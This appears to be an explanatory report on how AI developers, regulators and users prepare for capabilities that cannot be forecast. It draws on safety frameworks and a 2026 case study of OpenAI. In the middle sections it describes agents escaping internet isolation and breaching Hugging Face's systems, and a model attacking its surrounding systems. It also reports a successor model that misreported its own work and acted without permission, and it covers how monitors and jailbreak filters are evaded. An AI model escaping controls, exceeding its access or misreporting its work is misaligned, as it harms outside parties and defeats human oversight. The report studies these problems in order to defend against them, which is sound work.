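Testing is still useful even if it misses some capabilities. Suppose ten dangerous capabilities appear over several generations of models, and tests reveal eight of them before release. The developer can hold those models back until safeguards are ready, so only two capabilities are released before it has had time to prepare, rather than all ten.

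Testing is best at showing when a known capability has arrived. A developer that runs a good test on every new model, with a generous budget, doesn't need a forecast to know whether today's model has the capability. It would still need a forecast to start building a safeguard before a model with the capability exists.

Developers can use tests to estimate what capabilities people might elicit from a model later and how often rare behaviour might occur. They can measure how success rises with computation, or how risk rises from typical queries to the worst ones, and extrapolate. These estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, but a planner learns more from them than from 1,000 ordinary tests that find no problem.

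Tests before release are most likely to miss capabilities that nobody has thought to test for. Testers will find some of these by exploring a model freely, and they can then test every later model for them. The first model to have such a capability is therefore the most likely to be released before anyone notices the capability.

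## How have safety policies and laws coped with capabilities nobody forecast?

The leading AI companies have written rules for what to do when a model turns out to be dangerous, designed to work even if nobody knows when that will happen. The EU also asks companies to estimate the date. The best test of such plans so far came in 2026, when one of OpenAI's models crossed the highest threshold in the company's rules and OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers.

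### How a policy works without a forecast

A frontier safety policy links capability thresholds to tests and safeguards. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* set out the basic design, in which developers choose thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause if those safeguards aren't ready. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies also tend to commit to testing on a stated schedule and in ways that don't underestimate the model's capabilities.

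A thermostat works on the same principle. It keeps measuring the temperature and turns on the heating when the room gets cold, so it doesn't need a weather forecast. A developer that tests often enough can likewise start tightening safeguards when a model gets close to a threshold. This works only if the tests measure the right thing, no model goes from safely below a threshold to past it between two tests, and the developer is willing to stop if the safeguards aren't ready in time.

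Some safeguards still depend on forecasts. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy that companies can copy, requires a developer to have strong protection against theft of a model's weights before it trains a model that reaches the policy's hacking threshold. To comply, the developer must either predict which models might reach the threshold or protect every new model as though it will.

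Under the sample policy, a model reaches this threshold when it can solve hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours, succeeding half the time. A numerical threshold makes it fairly clear when a model has crossed it, but it can become outdated quickly, and it is no longer useful as a warning once every leading model has passed it. Nine months after METR last updated the sample, two models had nearly mastered even the 12-hour tasks in AISI's narrow hacking suite.

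### Triggers, margins and late safeguards

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better training methods) and every three months. Google DeepMind's first, from 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. If training compute grows tenfold every 1.2 years, a fourfold increase takes about nine months and a sixfold increase about 11. The three-month rules would usually have triggered tests first.

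OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is less specific. In it, OpenAI promises a full set of tests before release. Between releases, the company "may from time to time" run lighter ones, for example when it updates a model or has reason to believe the risks have changed. The second trigger is weak protection against surprises, because a company has no reason to test for a change it doesn't expect.

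To leave a margin for error, Anthropic and Google DeepMind designed their early tests to give a warning below the level they considered dangerous. OpenAI treats the result of one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and sometimes treats a threshold as crossed when it can't rule that out, but it gives no figure for its margin. This approach handles uncertainty about a test result quite well, but it doesn't allow for growth in capability between one test and the next, which calls for a separate calculation.

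OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

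OpenAI's thresholds cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. These criteria are sensible for setting priorities, but a risk that nobody has imagined can't meet the requirements to be plausible and measurable. OpenAI also keeps a list of "research categories", which are risks it is studying but doesn't yet tie to thresholds. In April 2025, these included models that undermine safeguards and models that deliberately do badly on tests.

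The companies have become less firm about what they will do if safeguards fall behind. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework let the company either hold back a model or switch to more precise tests. OpenAI has said since 2025 that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

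A serious argument for Anthropic's change is that if one careful company stops while the others carry on, less careful companies will build the most capable models. But a policy can work without forecasts only if the developer is willing to stop. Otherwise, when an unforeseen capability appears, the developer has to hope that the safeguard is ready.

Anthropic can still slow down after dropping the pledge. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the company delayed pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks. Anthropic said no safety incident prompted the decision. The delay is a reassuring sign of Anthropic's attitude, but outsiders can't plan around a pause that depends on the company's judgement at the time.

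### The EU asks for a date

A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to meet their extra safety duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code agree to divide "systemic risks", or society-wide risks, into tiers based on how capable a model is. Under Measure 1.1, they must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached.

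The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. For example, a company might give a 20 per cent chance of passing the next hacking tier within six months and a 60 per cent chance within a year. It has to justify these numbers and state its assumptions and uncertainties. Even a poor forecast is useful in this form, because someone can later check which assumption was wrong. Without a written forecast, a company can easily believe afterwards that it saw a capability coming.

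The code supplements these estimates with tests. Under Measure 1.2, companies are to run light tests throughout a model's life, triggered by things like elapsed time, training compute, the number of users or the computation allowed per answer. They must also complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. If the forecast is wrong, the tests should still detect the capability, provided someone has defined a tier for it.

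In March 2026, the companies that had signed the code discussed forecasting with the Commission. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* presents the estimates as a central proposal of the meeting, although Measure 1.1 already called for them. The newer idea was to combine forecasts from across the industry, including those of computing capacity, data and the efficiency of training methods, so that the Commission could see where the whole field is heading.

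Combining companies' forecasts could reveal a risk that is not apparent from any single estimate. Suppose five companies each see a 10 per cent chance of passing a dangerous tier in the next six months. If those chances were independent, the chance that at least one company passes it would be 41 per cent. The true figure would probably be lower, because the companies use similar methods and chips, so their chances are linked. Even so, the median company's forecast is the wrong one to plan around, because the public needs protection from the first dangerous model, whichever company trains it.

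Averaging forecasts also doesn't correct a mistake they all share. If every company extrapolates the same trend, the average won't show that the trend is about to speed up.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also the public summary of the framework it keeps for the EU. It has three tiers each for hacking, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but it gives no dates for reaching them. OpenAI may have given dates to the EU's AI Office in the full version, but outsiders can't compare its forecasts with what happened later in 2026.

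In September, OpenAI's Astra model reached the Critical threshold for hacking, which has practically the same definition as the third and highest of OpenAI's hacking tiers. That left OpenAI without a next tier for which it could estimate an arrival date. Under METR's sample policy, a company always keeps at least one tier beyond what its models can do. OpenAI therefore has to define a level of hacking ability more dangerous than Critical before its models reach it.

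The forecasts would be more useful if the AI Office had people to examine them. In a statement accompanying the code, the independent experts who led its drafting complained that nobody at the Office had the job of following frontier AI development and considering what it meant for the Office's work. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit. A small team that knew the field could at least ask why two companies with similar models gave very different dates.

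### What California and New York ask

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds, assess catastrophic risks and choose safeguards. They must also report serious incidents to the state and regularly send it summaries of their risk assessments for internal use of their models. The law doesn't require developers to estimate when they will reach their next threshold.

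The law covers "foreseeable and material" risks of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident. OpenAI also uses the phrase "foreseeable and material" in the framework it wrote to comply. It is hard to see how a law could punish a company for failing to plan for something nobody could have foreseen. But "foreseeable" is broader than "forecast", because a company may be able to foresee that a model might eventually break out of a test environment while having no idea when.

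Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act relies on published plans and prompt incident reports, and does not require developers to forecast capabilities. Developers have 72 hours to report serious incidents. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Incident reports can help other developers avoid a surprise only after it has happened once.

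### OpenAI foresees stronger hackers

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, well before any of its models came close to the framework's thresholds. Two years later, Coulton (2025) wrote in *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg Government report, that the company was planning on the assumption that new models could pose a High risk. OpenAI was training models to respond safely to harmful requests, adding layers of safeguards and setting up a council of experienced cyber defenders.

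In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. It chose that classification as a precaution, without proof that the model had crossed the threshold. Up to this point, the plan had worked as intended, since OpenAI had listed the capability and publicly prepared for it about two months in advance.

### The Hugging Face incident

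In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account of OpenAI's reports, the main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release.

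An internal service that OpenAI's agents were misusing became unstable on 4 July, and the company began treating this as a security incident the next day. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July, about a week after this early sign of trouble. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out.

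OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the training of its leading models, which it considered the riskiest work, and had left some other jobs that used tools unmonitored.

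The incident was partly a failure to predict a capability, but the safeguards already existed. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, in a retrospective test, the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have prevented the incident. OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. In that replay, Business Today reports, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

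OpenAI ran both tests itself, already knowing what had gone wrong. An alert also helps only if someone understands it and acts. Still, a 30-hour warning would have given the company plenty of time to stop the test. Monitoring would probably have limited the damage even if nobody had predicted what the agents would try.

The framework contributed to this gap. It required safeguards before release for models with High capability, and also during development for those with Critical capability. The July model was never going to be released, and it was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. If its hacking ability was also similar, the rules for development wouldn't have applied to it.

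OpenAI had also foreseen this kind of danger in general terms, since its research categories included models that undermine safeguards. But it had no threshold for that behaviour and, it seems, no good test for it. After the incident, it used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the breach to build a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without the safeguards of the public version, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, often enough to be easily found by anyone who thought to look for it.

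### "Cannot rule out"

The second surprise of the summer went much better. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development that had played no part in the July incident. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests.

A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI went from its first High release to possibly having a Critical model in six months. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, which would mean about 2.4-fold growth by August.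 But the definition of Critical doesn't mention task length, so a planner couldn't have used this trend to predict when a model would reach the threshold.

Without waiting for certainty, OpenAI put Astra under stricter security, extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, and paused any internal work with it that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

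On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said teams would have to wait as long as it took to bring their work up to the new standard.

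The Critical threshold explains the extra restrictions on Astra, but OpenAI describes the two-week pause as a response to the Hugging Face incident. Without that attack, OpenAI would still have had to protect Astra during development, but it might not have rebuilt the systems in which it trained all its leading models.

The large training run restarted on 28 August, and on 1 September OpenAI designated Astra Critical. Experts had watched the model find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combine them into working attacks. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the designation, but at first limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In tests where people tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters were meant to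 catch some of the requests it didn't refuse.

OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the first public warning. It could move this quickly because it had strengthened its hacking safeguards with each launch since February. If Astra's unexpected ability had been in an area where the company had no safeguards to build on, the delay would probably have been much longer, or the release much riskier.

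### Another escape and a cancelled release

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training gained limited internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. This time the company's monitoring system flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours, then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes this as the second such pause in three months.

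Two and a half hours is a great improvement on July, but it is slower than the company's target. Under the rules it described in August, staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was a false alarm. If this alert was top-priority, they missed the deadline by about two hours.

Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

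Weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, and in the test based on the July incident, Astra had never attacked the surrounding systems. A planner who expected this improvement to continue would have been wrong about the next version. Hacking ability had kept rising, but a model's honesty and restraint can get worse from one version to the next, so trends in behaviour are a much weaker basis for planning than trends in capability.

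The tests caught the problem before the model reached the public, which counts in the plan's favour. It is less clear how much the safety policy influenced the decision to hold the model back. thezvi notes that chief executive Sam Altman described this as a normal business decision, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, presents it as an example of delaying a model that needed more time to meet safety standards. Both could be true, because few customers want an agent that lies about its work. Holding back a dangerous model that customers do want will be a harder test of the policy.

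### Staged reviews and safety cases

By November, OpenAI had changed its plan considerably. It now divides a model's life into three stages and reviews the model and its safeguards before moving from one stage to the next.

| Stage | Where people use the model | Main protections | Checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of the model's alignment and of how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour |
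| Internal use | In employees' ordinary work, with access to the internet and company code | Alignment, misuse filters and monitoring | More safety tests, simulated attacks and, for the most capable models, outside testers |
| Public release | In products for customers | Alignment, misuse filters and investigation of suspicious users | None, but monitoring continues |

The checks before internal use address the main gap exposed in July, because they apply even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use altogether. During the research stage, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It also trains its leading models without live internet access.

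OpenAI also now requires safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. A safety case for a training job might claim that the agents can't reach the internet and support this with the results of attempts to break out. It might add that monitors would notice an escape within minutes and that staff could then stop the job.

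Under a safety case, someone has to argue convincingly that a model is safe before work can start, whereas a capability threshold lets work continue until a test shows that the model is dangerous. The argument needn't list every capability. It can rest, for example, on an agent having no route to the internet, which protects against many kinds of misbehaviour, including some that nobody has thought of.

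Safety cases were in use before 2026. Google DeepMind reviewed them before releasing models that had reached its thresholds, and in 2025 extended the practice to some large internal deployments. OpenAI's version applies earlier, during research, the stage at which the July incident began.

A safety case can still depend on an unstated forecast of a model's capabilities. OpenAI tests its isolation measures by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. If they fail, that is good evidence that similar models can't escape, but the model in training may turn out to be stronger than any of them. OpenAI underestimated a model in July, and the same error could make an unsound safety case look sound. Monitoring provides a second safeguard, but the model might be able to evade that too.

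METR's sample policy requires both a governance board and an outside organisation to approve the safety case for internal use of a model that could greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI's account mentions possible review by its own Safety Advisory Group and oversight by a committee of its foundation's board. thezvi thinks fully implementing OpenAI's proposals for safety cases would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but isn't sure that would be enough.

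OpenAI's new Control Room system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of receiving an instruction. If Control Room fails, the jobs it covers stop too. This is a sensible precaution, but in September OpenAI took hours to stop the job after noticing the problem. If OpenAI spent most of that time deciding what to do, being able to stop jobs faster won't save much time.

### Did the plan work?

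| Problem | Had OpenAI foreseen it? | When did OpenAI notice? | What did OpenAI do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's hacking ability | Yes, but it published no date | During development | Tightened security, delayed work and limited access |
| July attack on Hugging Face | Only in general terms | After the victim disclosed it | Paused training, rebuilt its research systems and extended monitoring |
| September internet access | Yes, after July | Within 15 minutes | Stopped the job, then paused for 11 days |
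| GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty and overreach | Yes, as a type of problem | In tests before release | Cancelled the release |

Someone who thinks the plan worked can cite three of the four rows to argue that a company doesn't need good forecasts if it learns this fast. OpenAI didn't need to know when Astra would become a dangerous hacker, because it had described the danger years earlier, tested for it and acted on the first serious evidence. It caught the September escape quickly and the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before release. Even the July attack led to better safeguards within weeks.

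Critics can reply that the July attack matters most because it was the one that hurt outsiders. The plan didn't prevent the attack or detect it in time, and several of its best features, such as monitoring every agent and isolating training from the internet, came afterwards. The attack also may not have been a one-off. In November, California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as calling the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That claim hasn't been tested in court, but even a fraction of that number would make the July attack look less like bad luck.

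The plan worked well for a capability that OpenAI had listed and was measuring, but badly where OpenAI had decided, without good evidence, that a model wasn't dangerous enough to watch. The critics are therefore right about July, but OpenAI needed safeguards that stayed on when its estimate was wrong, rather than a better forecast of hacking ability.

That is roughly what OpenAI has since built. It estimated in August that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the computation being monitored. A developer that could predict which models were dangerous could save much of that money by monitoring only those. Because OpenAI can't predict this, it also pays to monitor models that would never have caused trouble.

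OpenAI will also give four outside organisations, including METR, access to some of its unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, partly so that they can find failures it may not have anticipated. They could be especially useful in questioning assumptions that people inside the company no longer notice, as apparently happened with the one behind the unmonitored July test.

OpenAI was also lucky that the first serious failure was mild, since nothing in the plan ensured that it would be. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", and both companies were able to repair their systems and carry on. If the harm had been irreversible, the same quick reforms would have come too late.

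## What can an organisation do when it cannot forecast capabilities?

An organisation can prepare for AI capabilities it can't forecast. How it should prepare depends on what it doesn't know and on whether it builds, uses or regulates models.

| What nobody can predict | Developer | Organisation that uses models | Public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a known capability will arrive | Start building the safeguard at a warning level well below the danger | Fix the weaknesses that the capability would exploit | Help likely targets to prepare |
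| Which capabilities will arrive | Release in stages, restrict permissions, monitor use | Limit what the model can reach and keep a fallback | Collect incident reports and agree on responses in advance |
| What people will later get out of a finished model | Allow for it in the warning level and repeat the tests | Reassess after every update or new tool | Retest old models with new techniques |
| How often a rare behaviour will occur | Use several safeguards that fail in different ways | Have staff review the riskiest cases | Pool data from many organisations |

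### When should work on a safeguard start?

Suppose a developer has named a dangerous capability, can measure it, and has decided that danger begins at level *T*. It doesn't know when a model will reach *T*, so it needs a lower warning level, *W*, at which it starts building the safeguard. Several things can use up the gap between the two:

- The developer tests every *I* months. Its best model may pass *W* the day after a test, so the developer may find out *I* months late.
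- The safeguard then takes *L* months to build.
- Capability doubles every *D* months, so in those *L* + *I* months it grows by a factor of 2^((*L*+*I*)/*D*).
- Better elicitation later multiplies what people can get out of the model by *e*. (This *e* is just a label, and has nothing to do with the constant 2.718 in earlier formulas.)

The safeguard will be ready in time if *W* × *e* × 2^((*L*+*I*)/*D*) is no more than *T*. The highest safe warning level is therefore

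*W* = *T* / (*e* × 2^((*L*+*I*)/*D*))

Suppose, for illustration, that *L* is 6 months, *I* is 2 months, *D* is 4 months and *e* is 2. Capability doubles twice in the eight months of *L* + *I*, and better elicitation doubles it again, so *W* is one eighth of *T*. If danger begins at a 16-hour time horizon, work should start when a model reaches two hours. If capability doubles only every eight months, *W* is one quarter of *T*, or four hours.

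The next table starts from one eighth and changes one input at a time.

| Input and starting value | Warning level if the input halves | Warning level if the input doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time *D*, 4 months | 1/32 of *T* | 1/4 of *T* |
| Building time *L*, 6 months | 1/4.8 | 1/23 |
| Elicitation gain *e*, 2 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Test interval *I*, 2 months | 1/6.7 | 1/11 |

The doubling time matters most, but it is the input a developer knows least about and can do little to change. The building time is easier to control. If the safeguard already exists and staff only have to switch it on, *L* is close to zero and the warning level rises to about a third of *T*. Testing more often helps less, because most of the delay here comes from building.

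Overestimating the doubling time is worse than underestimating it. A developer that assumes four months when it is actually eight starts work eight months too early and wastes some money. One that assumes eight months when it is actually four starts four months too late, and must either delay the model's release by that long or release it unprotected.

Progress can also speed up after the developer has set the warning level. If the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic applied to this example, *W* would fall from one eighth of *T* to about one twenty-eighth. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a separate threshold for the speed of progress, which a company crosses when its models improve at five times the baseline rate over at least three months. That may be a good alarm for the start of runaway AI research, but it comes far too late to use for setting warning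 levels. At five times the speed, a doubling time of four months falls to 0.8 months and *W* falls to 1/2,048 of *T*, so in practice the safeguard would have to exist already.

The formula needs a measure that can keep doubling, such as a time horizon, rather than an exam score, which stops at 100 per cent. The formula also assumes smooth growth, though a planner who fears a threefold jump can divide *W* by three again. When measurements are noisy, a careful developer would compare the upper end of the interval with its warning level. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the developer would use 66.

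Developers refer to safety margins but rarely define them. In its framework, Google DeepMind says it may test more often, or adjust the level that triggers an alert, if the rate of progress suggests that its "safety buffer" is no longer adequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the framework only 10 per cent for evaluation frequency, partly because Google DeepMind doesn't explain what the buffer is. It also criticises tests that depend on somebody noticing a jump in capability, because by then the jump may be too large for safeguards to catch up. The EU's code of practice calls for a margin that covers later capability gains, weak elicitation and circumvented safeguards, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave such margins out.

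The tests have to be sensitive enough to detect a model at the warning level. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) recommends testing at the critical level and within a margin of it, and agreeing on thresholds while designing the test, before anyone sees the results. Its example of a threshold is a model whose code can spread through a computer network and cause damage 10 per cent of the time. At one eighth of that rate, 1.25 per cent, testers would need about 240 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success.

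Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so trials with people should be large enough to detect the smallest worrying uplift, such as fivefold, at least 95 per cent of the time. They also don't accept "no significant difference" as evidence of safety, because a small trial can easily produce that result with a dangerous model. Researchers should have to show that any effect is below a limit they set in advance.

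### Safeguards for dangers nobody has named

A developer can't set a warning level for a capability it hasn't thought of, so it has to rely on safeguards that work whatever the model can do.

The simplest measure is to restrict what the model can access. An agent that can read a company's bank accounts but can't make payments can't transfer money out of them unless it finds a way around the restriction. Safety standards put inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then instructions, because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. Removing a permission that the model doesn't need is probably closest to inherently safe design.

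Releasing a model in stages limits how many people a surprise can affect. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten conversations a day with a new model for two weeks, and one conversation in 100,000 reveals a dangerous ability. This trial has about a 75 per cent chance of revealing the ability. If ten million people had used the model in the same way from the start, the ability would have appeared about 1,000 times on the first day. The small trial is useful only if somebody recognises the ability when it appears, and if the first users resemble the later ones.

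Several safeguards together can be much stronger than any one of them, provided they fail for different reasons. If each of three filters misses one attack in ten and their failures are independent, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 2 per cent of attacks use a trick that defeats every filter, at least 20 in 1,000 get through. Ziosi and colleagues note that language models tend to be less safe in languages with little training text. An attack in such a language might get past a model's own refusals, the filter on its answers and the monitor if the filter and monitor are also language models trained on much the same data. Attackers are also persistent. One public competition collected over 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

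Monitoring can catch what the filters miss, but it produces many false alarms. Suppose ten of a million daily conversations are dangerous, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the rest. Staff receive about 1,009 alerts a day, of which nine are real. A monitor that checks one conversation at a time also misses harm that builds up slowly. Ziosi and colleagues cite a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The model had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, across many separate chats.

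An alert reduces risk only if someone acts on it in time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that allows itself one month to respond when its estimate of the risk becomes too high. In a simulation, somebody finds a universal jailbreak, a way of getting the model to answer almost any harmful request, and the risk passes the acceptable limit three months later. The developer therefore has two months to notice the problem. The three-month lag is an assumption, though, and an attacker who already had a plan and materials might need much less time.

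Drills show whether people can respond as fast as the plan assumes. In September OpenAI's staff began reviewing an alert within minutes but took two and a half hours to stop the job. A drill could have revealed such a delay earlier. A useful drill makes staff decide who has the authority to stop the system, stop it, and restore an older version. It should also include a case with unclear evidence, because that is when people hesitate most.

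Incident reports let one organisation learn from what surprised another, but so far this works poorly. Ziosi and colleagues report that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response, and that regulators may soon have more reports than they can handle. One proposal would require each report to include how far the damage has been contained. Another would set up channels for reporting critical flaws directly to the companies that need to fix them.

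Protecting against capabilities that people later draw out of a finished model is harder, especially once its weights are public. Nobody can draw out what the model never learned. Early evidence suggests that filtering the training data can prevent a model from learning complex subjects in science and engineering, though it works less well for simple tendencies such as toxicity. "Unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge after training, is much less durable because attackers can easily restore the knowledge. Both methods require the developer to identify the subject in advance, and a capable model with internet access may look up what it doesn't know.

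### Hospitals, banks and agencies

An organisation that buys access to a model can't retrain it and may not be told when it changes, but it can choose what to use the model for. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, suggests that public institutions sort each use by the type of risk, how sensitive the field is, and whether people can reverse an error. A chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours needs little protection, but a system that stops somebody's benefits needs much more because the person may miss the rent before anyone corrects the mistake.

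Xavier also recommends writing "if-then" rules before anything goes wrong. For example, if a certain kind of incident occurred, the agency would automatically tighten access, bring in an independent reviewer or suspend the system. It would also review incidents, near misses and model updates every three or six months. The proposals are sensible, but Xavier hasn't tested the framework in practice.

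Waiting for the next scheduled review is risky when a supplier updates its model, because an update can be better on average and still be worse on important cases. Suppose a hospital keeps 1,000 past cases with known answers. The old model gets 950 right and the new one gets 970 right, but the new model gets 15 cases wrong that the old one got right, and 12 of those involve doses for children. The hospital would find this only by comparing the two models case by case.

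An update can also make an old permission dangerous. A bank may have given its assistant access to an internal database that the first model could barely search. If the next model can write its own programs and combine records from several departments, the same permission lets it do far more. The bank should review permissions as well as accuracy at every update.

Staff can handle cases that a model can't be trusted with, but only if there are enough staff. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) works out how an organisation should decide which cases to send to staff as a model becomes less reliable. A worse model makes each automated decision riskier, which is a reason to send staff more cases, but their queue also gets longer, which is a reason to send fewer. The paper gives a condition under which the organisation should never send staff fewer cases as reliability falls, because the added risk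 outweighs the longer queue.

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications a day and its staff normally review the riskiest 100. The model gets worse, so the bank starts sending staff 200 a day, but they can review only 120. After five days, 400 applications are waiting. If the bank had cut review capacity to 100 a day because the model was working well, 500 would be waiting.

The organisation also needs a way to work without the model, in case it becomes unsafe or its developer withdraws it. A bank could keep its old fraud rules running in the background. A hospital could run one shift a month without the model to check whether staff still know how to work without it. These preparations cost money and look wasteful until they are needed. They also make it easier for a developer to withdraw a faulty model, because fewer customers would come to harm.

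### What public bodies can add

A government sees risks across the whole industry that no single company is responsible for. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what happens when prevention fails. Even very good prevention fails eventually. If safeguards stop 99 per cent of dangerous episodes, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 63 per cent.

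The policies also treat each danger separately, and a real emergency may not fit one category. For example, a hacking attack might disable a biology laboratory's safety systems, or a model might copy itself to outside computers without becoming any more capable. It isn't obvious who should act in either case. Mengesha worries that the people responsible would first discuss this during the crisis.

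Other fields have tried to avoid this. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and the nuclear industry has a common scale for describing accidents. Mengesha proposes a similar system for AI, a "scenario response registry" run by a public authority. An independent panel would write the scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts in the plans.

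Suppose a developer plans to cut off a misbehaving model at once, while a hospital's plan assumes 48 hours' notice. Each plan makes sense alone, but the registry would reveal the conflict while there was still time to fix it. People don't have to agree on how likely a scenario is to use the registry, but they do depend on the panel to think of useful scenarios. Even so, a plan for losing access to a model would help whatever caused the loss.

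To discourage empty promises, Mengesha suggests that companies could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The bond would be hard to enforce if the trigger were vague. Companies would also have a reason to choose triggers that would almost never be met, so someone would have to check the triggers as well as the promises.

### Planning under deep uncertainty

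Climate and water planners have faced similar problems for decades and have developed methods for what they call deep uncertainty. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* defines this as a situation where the parties to a decision don't know, or can't agree on, how to describe the system, which outcomes matter most or how likely the inputs are. AI fits the definition fairly well. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty about what effects frontier models will have from uncertainty about how likely those effects are, and safety planners usually face both.

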